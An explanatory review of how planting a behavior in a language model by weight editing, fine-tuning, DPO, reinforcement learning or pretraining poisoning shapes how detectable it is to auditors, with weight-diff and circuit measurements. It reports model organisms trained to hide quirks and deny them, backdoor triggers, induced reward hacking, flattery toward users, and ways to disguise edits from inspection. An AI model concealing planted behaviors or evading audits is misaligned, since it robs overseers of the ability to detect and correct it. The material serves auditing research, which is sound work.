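# How the way a behavior is planted in a language model affects where it sits and how easily it is found

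## Ways to plant a behavior and what can be measured afterwards

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large amount of general text, which is called pretraining. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example conversations, comparisons of better and worse answers, and rewards for answers the model generates itself. Training also produces habits that nobody chose, and some of these are hard to notice in conversation. Researchers look for them through interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and auditing, which searches for hidden or unwanted behavior.

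Researchers can score a tool for finding hidden behavior only if they know the right answer. If a tool reports that a commercial chatbot flatters its users because flattery earned high ratings in training, there is no known answer to check the report against. Researchers therefore train a model to have a specified behavior, called a quirk, and test whether the tool recovers it. The trained model is called a "model organism", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes and adopts the auditing game, in which a tool is scored by how much it improves an investigator's success at finding the quirk. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 models for this purpose, with 14 different behaviors ranging from flattery to secret geopolitical loyalties.

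Planting a behavior makes a test less realistic, as researchers who do it acknowledge. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) trains models to follow small decision trees, which turn ten named fields into a yes or a no, because a trained-in rule is stable and comes with an exact answer key. *Pando* defends this artificial setting by arguing that a tool that struggles with so simple a case is unlikely to manage a real audit. This argument applies only to tools that fail, since a tool that succeeds may have done so because the behavior was planted.

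Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that training on a single narrow topic can leave traces inside a model that can be read even while it processes unrelated web text. They suspect a form of overfitting: every training sample shares one concept, so the model learns a constant bias towards that concept. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, urge caution about applying results from narrowly finetuned models to other settings. Anthropic does, however, report aligning its Claude models with generated documents, example answers and reinforcement learning, methods that are also used to plant quirks. The more obvious difference is that a developer trains on a wide mixture of material, while the maker of a model organism often trains on only one subject.

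### The parts of a transformer

The models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The layers share the same design, but each has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this vector. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Activations are the values that all these parts produce when the model processes a particular text. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a statement is true.

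### Eight routes for one preference

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for Italian dishes in OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose training data is public, and in a small Gemma model from Google. The trigger for this quirk is any mention of food, and the reaction is an Italian recommendation. A reply counts if it recommends something Italian as its main suggestion or favors Italian food in a comparison, but not if it only mentions pasta in passing. The quirk expression rate is the share of replies to food prompts that meet this standard.

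Weight editing changes a model's weights directly, without ordinary training. The researcher picks one or more weight matrices, usually in the MLPs, and computes a change to them. ROME, an early method, treats such a matrix W as a lookup table that maps a vector k, which represents a subject, to a vector v, which encodes a fact about it. ROME solves for a small change Δ such that (W + Δ)k = v\*, where v\* is a vector that makes the model produce the new fact. MEMIT spreads many such changes over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts Δ so that a sample of other inputs keep their old outputs. Each edit replaces the object of a single claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F. A general taste for Italian food fits this format badly, because the researcher would have to break it into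 many single claims, such as "the best quick dinner is" with "stir-fry" replaced by "risotto".

Transcript distillation is supervised fine-tuning on conversations that show the behavior. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a given text, token by token, and usually starts from a model already trained as an assistant. To plant a preference for Italian food, for example, the data might include a conversation in which a user asks for a quick dinner for four and the assistant proposes orecchiette with greens. The data doesn't need to state that the assistant likes Italian food. For each AuditBench behavior, Sheshadri and colleagues prompted a Claude model to act out the behavior, collected 3,000 demonstrations, and added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would otherwise behave normally. They computed the training loss only on the assistant's messages.

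Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on generated articles and reports that describe the behavior, using the same next-token prediction as in pretraining. For example, a food magazine article might mention that the assistant nearly always suggests a dish from Emilia-Romagna when asked for dinner ideas. Slocum and colleagues first write a long account of a world in which the claim they want to implant is true. A language model then proposes types of document and ideas for each type, writes the documents, and critiques and revises them. They train on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document opens with a short tag that is excluded from the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brings up the implanted claim in answer to unrelated questions. Planting a quirk rather than a fact requires an extra step, because the model has to start behaving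 as the documents describe. Hu, Wright and colleagues showed that this can happen in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, where they changed how often a model games its reward by training it on texts that discuss the practice without demonstrating it.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, learns from pairs. For one prompt x the data hold a preferred reply and a rejected reply, and training minimizes

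−log σ( β · [m(preferred) − m(rejected)] ), with m(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x).

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap. In the Italian case, the two replies answer the same food question in nearly the same way, but the preferred one recommends an Italian dish. Both share the same tone, length and layout, so the effects of these features should largely cancel and training should act mostly on the choice of dish. Szablewski and colleagues made their transcript data from the same pairs by keeping the prompt and the preferred reply and dropping the rejected one. Their two datasets therefore draw on the same Italian text but are used with different training objectives.

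In online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies during training instead of copying example answers. A scorer grades the replies, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely. To plant the preference for Italian food, a researcher would send food prompts and give a point for each Italian recommendation. The model must already recommend Italian food some of the time, or there is nothing to reward, which is one reason to start with supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic's original auditing game used both steps to train a model that secretly aimed to please its reward model, the program that grades answers in training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) rebuilt that model but replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies, because reinforcement learning can require complex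 infrastructure that has little open-source support. There is therefore little evidence on behaviors planted with online reinforcement learning.

To poison a model during pretraining, the experimenter scatters documents that show the behavior through the pretraining corpus, and the model learns from them as it does from everything else. For the running example, these might be forum threads in which every question about dinner gets an Italian answer. Later post-training may weaken or hide the behavior. Security researchers often plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular rare phrase.

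Integrated training mixes the quirk into an existing stage of the model's training, whereas post-hoc training adds a separate step at the end. For integrated training, Szablewski and colleagues reran OLMo's DPO stage from the checkpoint just before it, using altered data. A language model rewrote the preferred replies in food-related pairs to favor Italian dishes and left the rejected replies unchanged. This altered about 4,500 of the 378,301 pairs, or 1.2 percent. Their post-hoc DPO runs for the same quirk started from the finished model and used between 256 and 2,560 samples. The two methods therefore differ in starting point, length of training and how diluted the quirk data is, so a difference between the resulting models cannot be attributed to any one of these factors.

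The last route is distillation from a teacher, a model that already has the behavior. The teacher answers a set of food prompts, and a clean student model trains on the answers by supervised fine-tuning. The training objective is the same as in transcript distillation, but the text comes from a different source. Szablewski and colleagues did not filter the answers for Italian content. Their trained teachers show the preference in only about one food reply in eight, so most of the student's training examples probably contain no Italian recommendation. They also gave each student a different base model from its teacher's. When teacher and student share a base model, a trait can pass between them through outputs that seem unrelated to it, which is called subliminal learning.

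Model organisms often combine several routes. The rebuilt auditing-game model was trained first on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, then on DPO pairs in which it exploited those biases, and then with more DPO that taught it to keep quiet about them. The AuditBench models also went through a second round of training, which taught them not to confess. A label such as "synthetic-document model" may therefore describe only the first of several training stages.

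### Low-rank adapters

Cutting across all the training routes is a choice about which weights may move. Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns and learns an addition to it, so that the output for an input x becomes

h = W₀x + BAx,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, and BA has rank at most r. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the width of the largest GPT-3 model, a full update has about 151 million free numbers and a rank-4 adapter has 98,304. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Afterwards the engineer can add BA to W₀ and store the sum, which leaves a model of the original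 shape and speed.

LoRA can be applied to any subset of a model's weight matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues adapted only those in the attention heads and left the MLPs frozen. The AuditBench quirks use adapters of rank 64. The replication of the auditing-game model used rank 256 at each of its three stages and summed the adapters, so the total update to a matrix can reach rank 768. Szablewski and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights without adapters. LoRA's settings limit the rank of the weight change, so finding a low-rank change in a LoRA-trained model doesn't show how the behavior would have spread without that limit.

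### Four things "localized" can mean

Claims that a planted behavior is "localized" conflate different properties. One is sparsity, which means that training changed few individual weights. Researchers can measure it by subtracting the old weight matrix from the new one and counting the entries that are nonzero or that exceed some threshold. Another is low rank, which means that the change acts along few directions. A change can have either property without the other. A rank-1 update can alter every entry of a matrix, while an update confined to the diagonal of a square matrix alters few entries but can have full rank.

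Localization by layer measures how the change is distributed across the model's layers. A study might find that most of the total change is in the last quarter of the layers, and that every matrix there changed densely and at high rank. With weight editing, or with an adapter attached to only some layers, the researcher chooses in advance which layers can change.

Causal localization identifies the components a behavior depends on, rather than the weights that training changed. Researchers switch off a head or an MLP, or restore its original weights or activations, and check whether the model stops recommending Italian food. The components they find may not be the ones that training changed. An attention head that passes along the information that the user is asking about dinner may be essential to the quirk even though training never changed it. A layer may also change considerably during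 fine-tuning for reasons of format or tone, and restoring it may leave the preference for risotto intact.

### Searching with and without the original model

Finding a planted behavior is different from locating it inside the model, and its difficulty depends greatly on whether the investigator has the model from before the planting. Comparing the two models is called model diffing. The simplest measure is the activation difference, which is the fine-tuned model's residual-stream vector minus the original's at a given layer and token, when both models process the same text. Minder and colleagues average this difference over 10,000 samples of general text, at the middle layer and for the first five tokens only. The subtraction removes what the two models share and leaves the effect of training, which in a narrowly trained model is mostly the planted behavior.

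The measured difference also depends on which original the altered model is compared with. Szablewski and colleagues distinguish an ancestor, the checkpoint from before the DPO stage, from a sibling, which went through the same stage on unaltered data. The difference from the ancestor includes everything that ordinary DPO taught as well as the preference for Italian food. Comparing with a sibling removes most of what ordinary DPO taught, but an outside auditor will rarely have a sibling.

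Without a reference model, the investigator has only the suspect model. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. The investigator asks it questions, or writes the opening words of its answer and lets it continue. White-box methods read or alter its activations, and some of them work with or without a reference model. For example, an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe activations in words, accepts both raw activations and activation differences. The AuditBench tools don't need a reference model. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many real frontier models have no natural reference model, so success with diffing is weaker evidence about real audits than it may look.

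### Two kinds of robustness

Robustness to challenge is how well a planted behavior holds up when someone argues with the model without changing its weights. Slocum and colleagues test it by telling the model that its training included something false and asking it to answer from first principles, by having it criticize a text that repeats the implanted claim, by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns, and by giving it more room to reason before it answers. For the Italian preference, an equivalent test would be to tell the model that it has a cuisine bias and ask for dinner ideas again. Whether the model confesses to the preference is a separate question, because it may keep recommending risotto whether it admits the preference or denies it.

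Robustness to further training is how much of a planted behavior remains after the model is trained again. The further training might use ordinary conversations, or it might be safety training aimed at the behavior. Cloud and Slocum suggest that behavior planted by narrow training may fade under fine-tuning on unrelated data. What such a test can establish depends on the content of the later training. The AuditBench behaviors persist through the training against confession, but that training included new demonstrations of the behavior, so their persistence is weak evidence of durability. A cleaner test of the preference for Italian food would train the model further on conversations that don't mention food, and then ask it what to cook.

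## Measurements of which weights each route changes

The simplest way to see what planting a behavior did to a model is to subtract the old weights from the new ones. For weight editing, the formula determines much of this difference in advance. For the training routes, researchers have to measure it, and the result depends a good deal on how they count changes.

### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, which changes one matrix W, the second weight matrix of the MLP in a middle layer. The change is

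ΔW = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), with r = v\* − Wk.

The key k is the vector that enters W when the model processes the last token of the subject, for example "Space Needle". Meng and colleagues average it over 50 short random openings so that it doesn't depend on one context. They use gradient descent to find the value v\*, an output that makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris. The residual r is the difference between v\* and what W currently returns for k. C is the sum of kkᵀ over keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so it is large along the directions that ordinary inputs use most. Multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from those directions, which limits the damage to other facts. The denominator is a number that makes ΔWk equal r, so the edited matrix returns exactly v\* for k.

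ΔW has rank one because it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. The corresponding matrix in Meta's Llama 3 8B has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 14,336, or 18,432 numbers in total, determine the whole edit. The edit still changes nearly all of the matrix's 58.7 million entries, because each entry changes by the product of one number from the column and one from the row, and that product is almost never exactly zero.

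Meng and colleagues chose the middle layers based on their causal experiments, but they conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any given fact.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert many facts at once. They stack the keys of N new facts as the columns of a matrix K and the residuals as the columns of R, and compute

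ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹.

This is a least-squares compromise between the new facts and the old ones that C represents, and a weight on C sets how strongly the old facts are protected. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they divide the work among layers 3 to 8, each supplying a roughly equal part of the required change. After 10,000 edits the model gave the new answer to 96.7 percent of the edited questions, against 21.0 percent after 10,000 successive ROME edits. In each edited layer, the rank of the change can be as high as the number of facts. With 4,096 or more independent facts, the change to the example matrix could have full rank, so weight editing produces a low-rank change only when there are few facts.

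AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protects old facts more strictly. For a first batch of edits its formula is

ΔW = R Kᵀ P (K Kᵀ P + I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and P is a projection that removes the directions ordinary keys use. To build P, Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and keep only the directions along which those keys have almost no extent. The change then has practically no effect on any of the sampled facts, whereas MEMIT only penalizes such effects. The difference shows when edits pile up. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's success rate on a benchmark of false facts called CounterFact was 98.9 percent, and MEMIT's was 65.7 percent.

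### Tracing an edit

An inspector who has the model from before and after the edit can subtract one from the other and see at once which matrices changed. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, recovered much more than that. The rank of ΔW gives the number of edited facts. Multiplying ΔW by C cancels the factor C⁻¹ in the formula, and the rows of the product are then combinations of the edited subjects' keys. Sun and colleagues take a list of candidate subjects, compute a key k for each, and score it by

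ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖,

where the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the recovered directions. A score near 1 means that the candidate's key lies almost entirely within them.

For batches of 10 to 100 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, this ranking recovered 93 to 100 percent of the edited subjects in GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Comparing only the two models' output probabilities worked about as well for some small batches but much worse for many large ones, with recall as low as 43 percent for 100 AlphaEdit edits.

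To find which fact about each subject was edited, Sun and colleagues look for the question on which the model's confidence rose from low to nearly certain. For MEMIT on CounterFact, the correct question template ranked first in 35 to 57 percent of cases and in the top 20 in at least 94 percent. On zsRE, a question-answering benchmark, it ranked first in at most 40 percent. The attack needs candidate lists that contain the right answers, and the inspector must know which editing method was used. A rough estimate of C is sufficient, and 100 text samples were enough to produce one for MEMIT.

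An edit can also be altered to hide which subjects it changed while still installing the same facts. Sun and colleagues built a defense that mixes the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into ΔW without changing its effect on the edited subjects. In Llama 3, the average position of the true subjects in the ranking fell from 51, which is close to the best possible average for 100 edits, to 394, while MEMIT's success rate stayed at about 95 percent.

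Without the original weights, the inspector has to find signs of the edit in the edited matrix itself. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first looks for the edited layer. In a ROME edit, every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same row vector. In GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, more than 80 percent of those multiples share a sign, so the edit shifts most rows of the matrix in the same direction. The rows become much more similar to one another, by a factor of more than 175 for one type of fact in GPT-2 XL, so the edited layer stands out. In the newer Llama 3, the signs split about evenly and the similarity hardly changes, so this check fails.

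They had more success recovering the new answer. They put an edited matrix into the model, fed the model a fixed string of meaningless tokens, and trained one of the remaining layers until the model produced the new answer. After training on 600 edited matrices, the method recovered the new answer for 88 to more than 99 percent of unseen edits made with ROME or a refined version of it. All 600 came from edits to the same original model, so an investigator would need that model, or a supply of known edits to it, for this training. The success rate for MEMIT was 91 percent in Qwen2.5 and 66 percent in Mistral 7B, and for AlphaEdit it was below 3 percent.

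The singular value decomposition helps explain the gap. It writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a size called its singular value. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of a ROME-edited matrix points almost exactly along the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Youssef and colleagues deleted the 11 largest pieces and recovered the model's original answer in 94.5 percent of cases. In Llama 3, the similarity to the largest piece is only 0.20, and they had to delete 15 pieces to reach 80 percent. To undo AlphaEdit in Llama 3, they deleted 2,162 pieces, more than half of the total, and recovered the original answer in 64 percent of cases. AlphaEdit's projection evidently keeps the edit out of the largest pieces, where it would be easy to notice. With ROME and MEMIT, the trace of an edit can be specific to one fact. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed chosen edits and kept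 most of the others by shrinking individual entries within the large pieces, in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models from before and after each stage of post-training. It counts a weight as unchanged if its value moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The paper classes DPO as reinforcement learning. In Tulu 3, an open family of assistant models, the DPO stage left 81.4 percent of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version and 95.2 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version.

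Published models differ in many ways besides the training method, so *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison, using Qwen3-8B and mathematical data. Supervised fine-tuning of the pretrained model left 8.1 percent of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning from the resulting checkpoint, with a reward for correct answers, left 77.2 percent unchanged. On-policy distillation from the same checkpoint, in which the model (the student) writes its own answers and a stronger model (the teacher) supplies a target for every token, left 51.6 percent unchanged. The figure for distillation stayed between 48.6 and 57.1 percent when the researchers changed the size of the student or the teacher, or switched from mathematics to code.

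In this comparison, supervised fine-tuning started from a raw pretrained model, while the other two methods started from one that had already learned to answer mathematical questions in the desired style. This difference in how much was left to learn may explain some of the gap between 8.1 and 77.2 percent.

Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that updates are sparse mainly because the training text is close to what the model would have written anyway. They found that supervised fine-tuning on the model's own best answers also gave sparse updates. Penalizing drift and capping the size of gradients, two common ways to keep a model near its starting point, made little difference to sparsity. If they are right, the source of the training text matters more than whether the training is supervised or reinforcement learning.

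The pattern has exceptions. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning left 60 percent of one model's weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left only 47 percent of another's unchanged. An inspector who found that 55 percent of an unfamiliar model's weights were unchanged couldn't tell from that number how the model was trained.

The sparse updates have nearly full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of the change in four models, one of them trained with DPO, and found that it averaged between 99.2 and 99.8 percent of the maximum. A fifth of the entries in the 4,096-by-14,336 matrix is more than 11 million numbers, or about 2,900 per row, and rows with so many changes in different places are unlikely to be combinations of one another. Nearly every weight matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed entries, and only the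 small normalization layers stayed almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues likewise found that the share hardly varies with depth in the middle of the network. Supervised fine-tuning, unlike reinforcement learning, also changed much of the output matrix that turns the final vector into token probabilities.

Exact rank counts a tiny direction the same as a large one. For example, if an engineer adds a rank-one change to a matrix and then rounds every entry, the rounding errors will usually give the difference full rank. Shen and colleagues instead use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of ΔW divided by the square of the largest one. It is small when a few directions account for most of the change.

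By this measure, supervised fine-tuning used more directions as training went on, while reinforcement learning used fewer. On-policy distillation stayed within a narrow range and ended with about as few directions as reinforcement learning. When Shen and colleagues restricted the rest of training to 16 directions found early on, on-policy distillation did as well as before, but supervised fine-tuning got much worse. A reinforcement-learning update can therefore have nearly full rank by the exact count even though most of its size lies along a few directions.

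### How much of the sparsity is rounding

Most of these models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighboring values grows with their size. Near 0.02 it is about 0.00012, so if training moves a weight by 0.00005, saving the model rounds the weight back to its original value.

Training software often keeps a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, which can record changes too small for bf16. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that during a run of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, more than 99 percent of the 32-bit weights changed at each step, but fewer than 1 percent of the bf16 weights did. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that most weights in Qwen3-8B have a size between 0.001 and 0.1, while most updates from a single step are between 0.0000001 and 0.000001. Only 1.27 percent of the nonzero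 updates were large enough to change a weight after rounding to bf16.

These figures describe one step and exaggerate the effect on a finished model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that small updates add up in the 32-bit copy until the stored bf16 value changes. Two updates of 0.00005 in the same direction add up to 0.0001, which is more than half the gap between neighboring bf16 values near 0.02, so the bf16 weight changes. Without a 32-bit copy, rounding would discard both updates.

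The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) collects cases, mostly from training models that control robots. In one, keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights while distilling a 4-billion-parameter language model raised its score from 0.143 to 0.187. Training a model organism at a low learning rate without such a copy might make its weight changes look sparse, whatever the objective.

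Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the rounding explanation in *The Path Not Taken*. They raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning so that fewer updates would be rounded away, and most of the sparsity disappeared.

Zhu and colleagues also object to the fixed threshold of 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude, neighboring bf16 numbers are closer together than that, so the threshold misses real changes. They count a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is identical. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a mathematics model trained with GRPO, they report 53.8 percent of weights unchanged, while Wu and colleagues, who used the fixed threshold, report 77.4 percent for the same pair of models. For DeepCoder-1.5B the two figures are 45.5 and 70.3 percent. With the stricter count, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged across the models that Zhu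 and colleagues examined, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 percent. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but it does not always change only a small part of the network.

### Off the principal directions

Zhu and colleagues think rounding alone can't explain the sparsity, because their training software accumulates in 32 bits. They think something must also be steering the visible changes towards particular places.

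One proposal is that an update passes through three "gates". First, reinforcement learning on the model's own answers allows only a small change in behavior at each step. The structure of the pretrained weights then directs this change away from the principal directions, which are those with the largest singular values in the original matrix. Finally, rounding hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparse.

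Several measurements fit this account. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same starting point, with different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, the number of weights changed in both of two runs divided by the number changed in either was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. Shen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning rotated the principal directions of a representative layer by more than 10 degrees and changed the singular values by about 0.1%. On-policy distillation rotated the directions by about 1 degree and changed the singular values by about 0.01%. Reinforcement learning rotated the directions by less than half a degree and changed the singular values by about 0.001%.

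Zhu and colleagues also restricted which weights reinforcement learning could change. Results were markedly worse when it could change only the principal weights, the entries that contribute most to the components with large singular values. Training only small weights outside that set closely followed the course of unrestricted training.

Measurements of where visible changes land are weaker evidence than they seem, because rounding could produce much of the pattern. Shen and colleagues found that 73 percent of the visible changes from reinforcement learning fell on the smallest 30 percent of weights, against 32 percent for supervised fine-tuning. But bf16 numbers are spaced more closely near zero, so a change of a given size is more likely to show up in a small weight than in a large one. Even updates spread evenly over the matrix would seem to favor small weights and avoid the principal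 ones, which tend to be large. The same effect would make separate runs from one starting model appear to change the same weights. Wu and colleagues found that the changes from different reinforcement-learning runs are nearly perpendicular, so even if the runs tend to change the same weights, they don't move them in the same direction.

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same lead author, revises part of this account. It measures how much training disturbs the singular values on a scale where a random change of the same size scores 1. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the averages for each type of matrix ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 for reinforcement learning and from 89 to 1,364 for the supervised fine-tuning that came before it. Reinforcement learning therefore shows no special tendency to preserve the singular values, since a random change of that size would also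 barely move them. Supervised fine-tuning is the unusual case because it concentrates on changes that alter them. The small drift under reinforcement learning also contributes little to performance. When Zhu and colleagues restored the original singular values after training, the model kept most of its gains.

### From mathematical skill to planted behavior

Whether a weight change is sparse does not determine whether it is low-rank or confined to one layer. A ROME edit has rank one and sits in one layer, but it alters nearly every entry of the matrix it edits. A typical reinforcement-learning update alters a minority of entries, but it has nearly full rank and reaches every layer. Screening for low-rank changes would detect a few ROME edits but probably miss a behavior planted with DPO on all the weights. Screening for changes in a single layer would miss that behavior too.

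It is uncertain how far these training results apply to quirks. Most of the runs taught mathematical or reasoning skill, and none planted a known behavior. The supervised run with the very large effect on singular values turned a general model into a reasoning model, which is a much bigger change than teaching a preference for Italian food from a few thousand conversations. The DPO results are closer to planting a quirk, but Tulu's DPO stage trained general helpfulness on a broad mixture of prompts. If sparsity depends on how close the training text is to the model's own writing, DPO on replies that another model rewrote to favor Italian food might change more weights than Tulu's DPO stage did.

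The Italian-food models of Szablewski and colleagues would be well suited to testing whether the transcript and DPO objectives change the weights differently, because both versions share the same preferred replies and neither uses adapters. The test would consist of subtracting the weights. The AuditBench models are less suitable because they use low-rank adapters.

The available weight measurements on planted behaviors were mostly made to detect backdoors. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a fixed rule recovered the exact trigger from the fine-tuned weights in all 14 runs with an ordinary backdoor. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares weight differences layer by layer after full fine-tuning and after LoRA. Such results show that the weights contain a readable trace of the trigger, but not how sparse the weight change is or what rank it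 has.

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) made GPT-2 agree with users' false statements by fine-tuning it on number sequences generated by a flattering copy of the model. They conclude that the internal changes resemble those of ordinary fine-tuning and are therefore hard to detect. Unlike a backdoor, this general tendency to agree has no trigger, so an inspector has no particular word or phrase to look for in the weights.

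## Interventions that show which components carry the behavior

Comparing a model's weights before and after training shows where they changed, but not which changes produce the planted behavior or which unchanged components it depends on. To find out, researchers change one part of the running model, leave the rest as it is, and check whether the behavior appears or disappears.

### Replacing activations and masking weights

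In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, only one of which sets off the behavior, and copies a component's activation from that run into the other. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, apply this to backdoors and measure the effect as

Δ = log p(y | x̃, a(x̃) ← a(x)) − log p(y | x̃).

Here x contains the real trigger, x̃ contains a fake trigger of the same length, a is the component's activation, and y is the first token of the response that the real trigger should produce. A large Δ means that the component carries information about the trigger. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses the method across two models, copying activations between a base model and its preference-tuned version, one layer at a time, while both process the same text.

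*Weight Patching* (2026) warns that a component with an important activation may not implement the behavior in its own weights, since it may only pass on what an earlier layer computed. Intervening on the weights avoids this problem. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) inserts fine-tuned weights into the original model for chosen components and tokens. Another option is to multiply a weight matrix, entry by entry, by a mask of ones and zeros, which keeps some weights and sets the others to zero.

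Either kind of intervention can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for the behavior. A component is necessary if the behavior fails when the researcher disrupts it, and sufficient if the behavior survives when the researcher keeps only that component. If two attention heads carry the same signal, each may be sufficient while neither is necessary, because the behavior survives when the researcher removes just one of them.

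### Attention heads after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied why reinforcement learning tends to damage a model's older skills less than supervised fine-tuning does. They used each method to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. They then searched the original model and both resulting models for the set of attention heads that the task depends on, which they call the circuit.

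The search uses pairs of chemistry questions that differ in one respect, such as the molecule or the letter of the correct answer. For each head it mixes two activations,

ã = (1 − m) · a + m · a′,

where a comes from the first question, a′ comes from the altered one, and m lies between 0 and 1. An optimizer adjusts every m so that the model gives the answer to the altered question while the sum of the m values stays small. By the end, each m is close to 0 or 1, and the heads near 1 form the circuit.

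The original model's circuit had 297 heads, or 51.6 percent of the model's total. The circuit had about 265 heads after supervised fine-tuning and about 296 after reinforcement learning. The supervised model kept 52 percent of the original circuit's heads, and the reinforcement-learning model kept 68 percent. In the runs that scored highest on the new task, they kept 59.0 and 72.5 percent, respectively, after two passes through the data.

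These overlaps look less impressive compared with chance. The model has 576 heads, so 265 picked at random would include about 46 percent of the original circuit, and 296 would include about 51 percent. The supervised model's 52 percent is only slightly above chance. The reinforcement learning model's overlap is clearly above chance, although a circuit containing half of all the heads is not very localized.

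Rojas Nunez and colleagues also scored each head separately for necessity and sufficiency. They measured necessity by how much the log-probability of the answer dropped when they disrupted the head, and sufficiency by how much of the behavior returned when they kept only that head. Supervised fine-tuning produced a cluster of heads that scored high on both, which they call "critical specialists". After reinforcement learning, the scores stayed close to those of the original model, and few heads stood out. If quirks followed the same pattern, an auditor who switched off heads one at a time would be more likely to notice a quirk from supervised fine-tuning than one from reinforcement learning.

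Nobody has shown that different ways of planting a behavior put it in different components. The experiment by Rojas Nunez and colleagues used one model and one task, and the task was a skill, not a planted behavior. It covered only attention heads, so it can't show what happened in the MLPs. The reinforcement-learning run started from the supervised model, so the experiment compares supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. If the supervised model had already lost about half of the original circuit, reinforcement learning must have brought some of those heads back, which Rojas Nunez and colleagues think may have happened. Noise in the search for the circuit could produce the same result if several sets of heads can do the same job.

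Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, found a similar contrast between concentrated and spread-out processing. They studied the connections between attention blocks and MLPs, and estimated what would happen to the loss L if they cut each one:

ΔL ≈ −⟨∇L, O⟩,

where O is the output that the connection carries and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the receiving end. This is much cheaper than cutting every connection in turn, but it is only an approximation.

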